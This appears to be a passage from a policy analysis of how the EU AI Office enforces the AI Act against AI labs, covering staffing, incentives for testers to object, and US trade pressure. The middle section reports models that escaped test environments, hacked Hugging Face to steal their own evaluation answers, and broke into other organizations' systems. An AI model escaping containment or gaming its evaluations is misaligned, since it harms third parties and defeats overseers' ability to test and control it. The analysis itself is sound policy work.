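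The new recruits will have less job security than traditional civil servants. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes an initial one-year contract that can be extended to a total of six years. The posts also depend on future EU budgets. Applicants must be EU citizens and know a second EU language, so the office could not hire someone like Davies, an American, unless he also had an EU passport. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities has slowed recruitment further, and that Europe has too few technical experts.

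The office can make up for some of this by calling on outsiders. In June the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and the Commission can choose panel members to carry out evaluations. The experts have careers elsewhere, so a dispute with the Commission would probably harm them less than it would harm an employee hoping for a new contract.

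Short contracts can offset the benefit of legal power. The protected government tester in the earlier table had a threshold of $500,000 for objecting. An AI Office tester might have a job worth $300,000, because the contract is short, and a one-in-ten chance of losing it for objecting. If the Commission's powers give an objection a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the tester's threshold is $300,000. If the Commission is reluctant to use those powers and the chance is one in fifty, the threshold rises to $1.5 million, almost as high as the lab researcher's. These numbers are invented, but a legal power does little to encourage objections if superiors won't use it.

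### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's first big challenge began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, they were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three other organizations during testing.

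Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to an October Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said that month that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

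Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies.

The AI Act is hard to apply to the two incidents because it exempts research, and both happened during testing. The Commission argues that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is a product law, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

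The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, since a model that hacks another company does the same damage whether or not it is for sale. It is unclear whether courts will accept that reading, and the answer affects more than these two cases. If the exemption also covers models that a lab keeps for internal use, a company could withhold a model from release and leave the EU with little power over the remaining danger.

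A clear duty does little if nobody enforces it. OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The Commission could not yet impose fines. It now can, although models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

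### Pressure on the Commission

AI companies had resisted the Commission before its powers took effect. Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model. IAPP reports that a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission would be able to insist on access to Mythos from August. In June, Anthropic agreed to provide access, after the EU had asked for months.

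The approaching deadline may have helped, but UK AISI had no legal power and still received the same model earlier, before Anthropic announced it, through good relations. Legal power should secure access even when relations are bad, while access that depends on good relations can be lost, as UK AISI's was in September.

The US government can put pressure on the Commission through trade. In July the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law, and Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so the people who would approve a hold on an American model have to consider what retaliatory tariffs could cost European exporters. No AI Office tester owns shares in those exporters, but the tester's superiors could still reject a hold because of that cost.

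Member states also have less visible influence, for example by helping to set the budget that pays for new enforcement staff. They and the European Parliament were negotiating a Commission proposal to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until as late as December 2027. The proposal left the powers over general-purpose models in place, but it suggests that European politicians are willing to postpone AI rules.

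There is also pressure to act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Commission to give the AI Office the political backing and expertise to "act immediately". European bodies responsible for data protection and fundamental rights have called for strong enforcement.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used any of its powers to hold back a release. It had gained them only four months earlier, so this is weak evidence that it never will. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. An emergency order could keep a model off the market much sooner, if the Commission were willing to risk a dispute with the US government.
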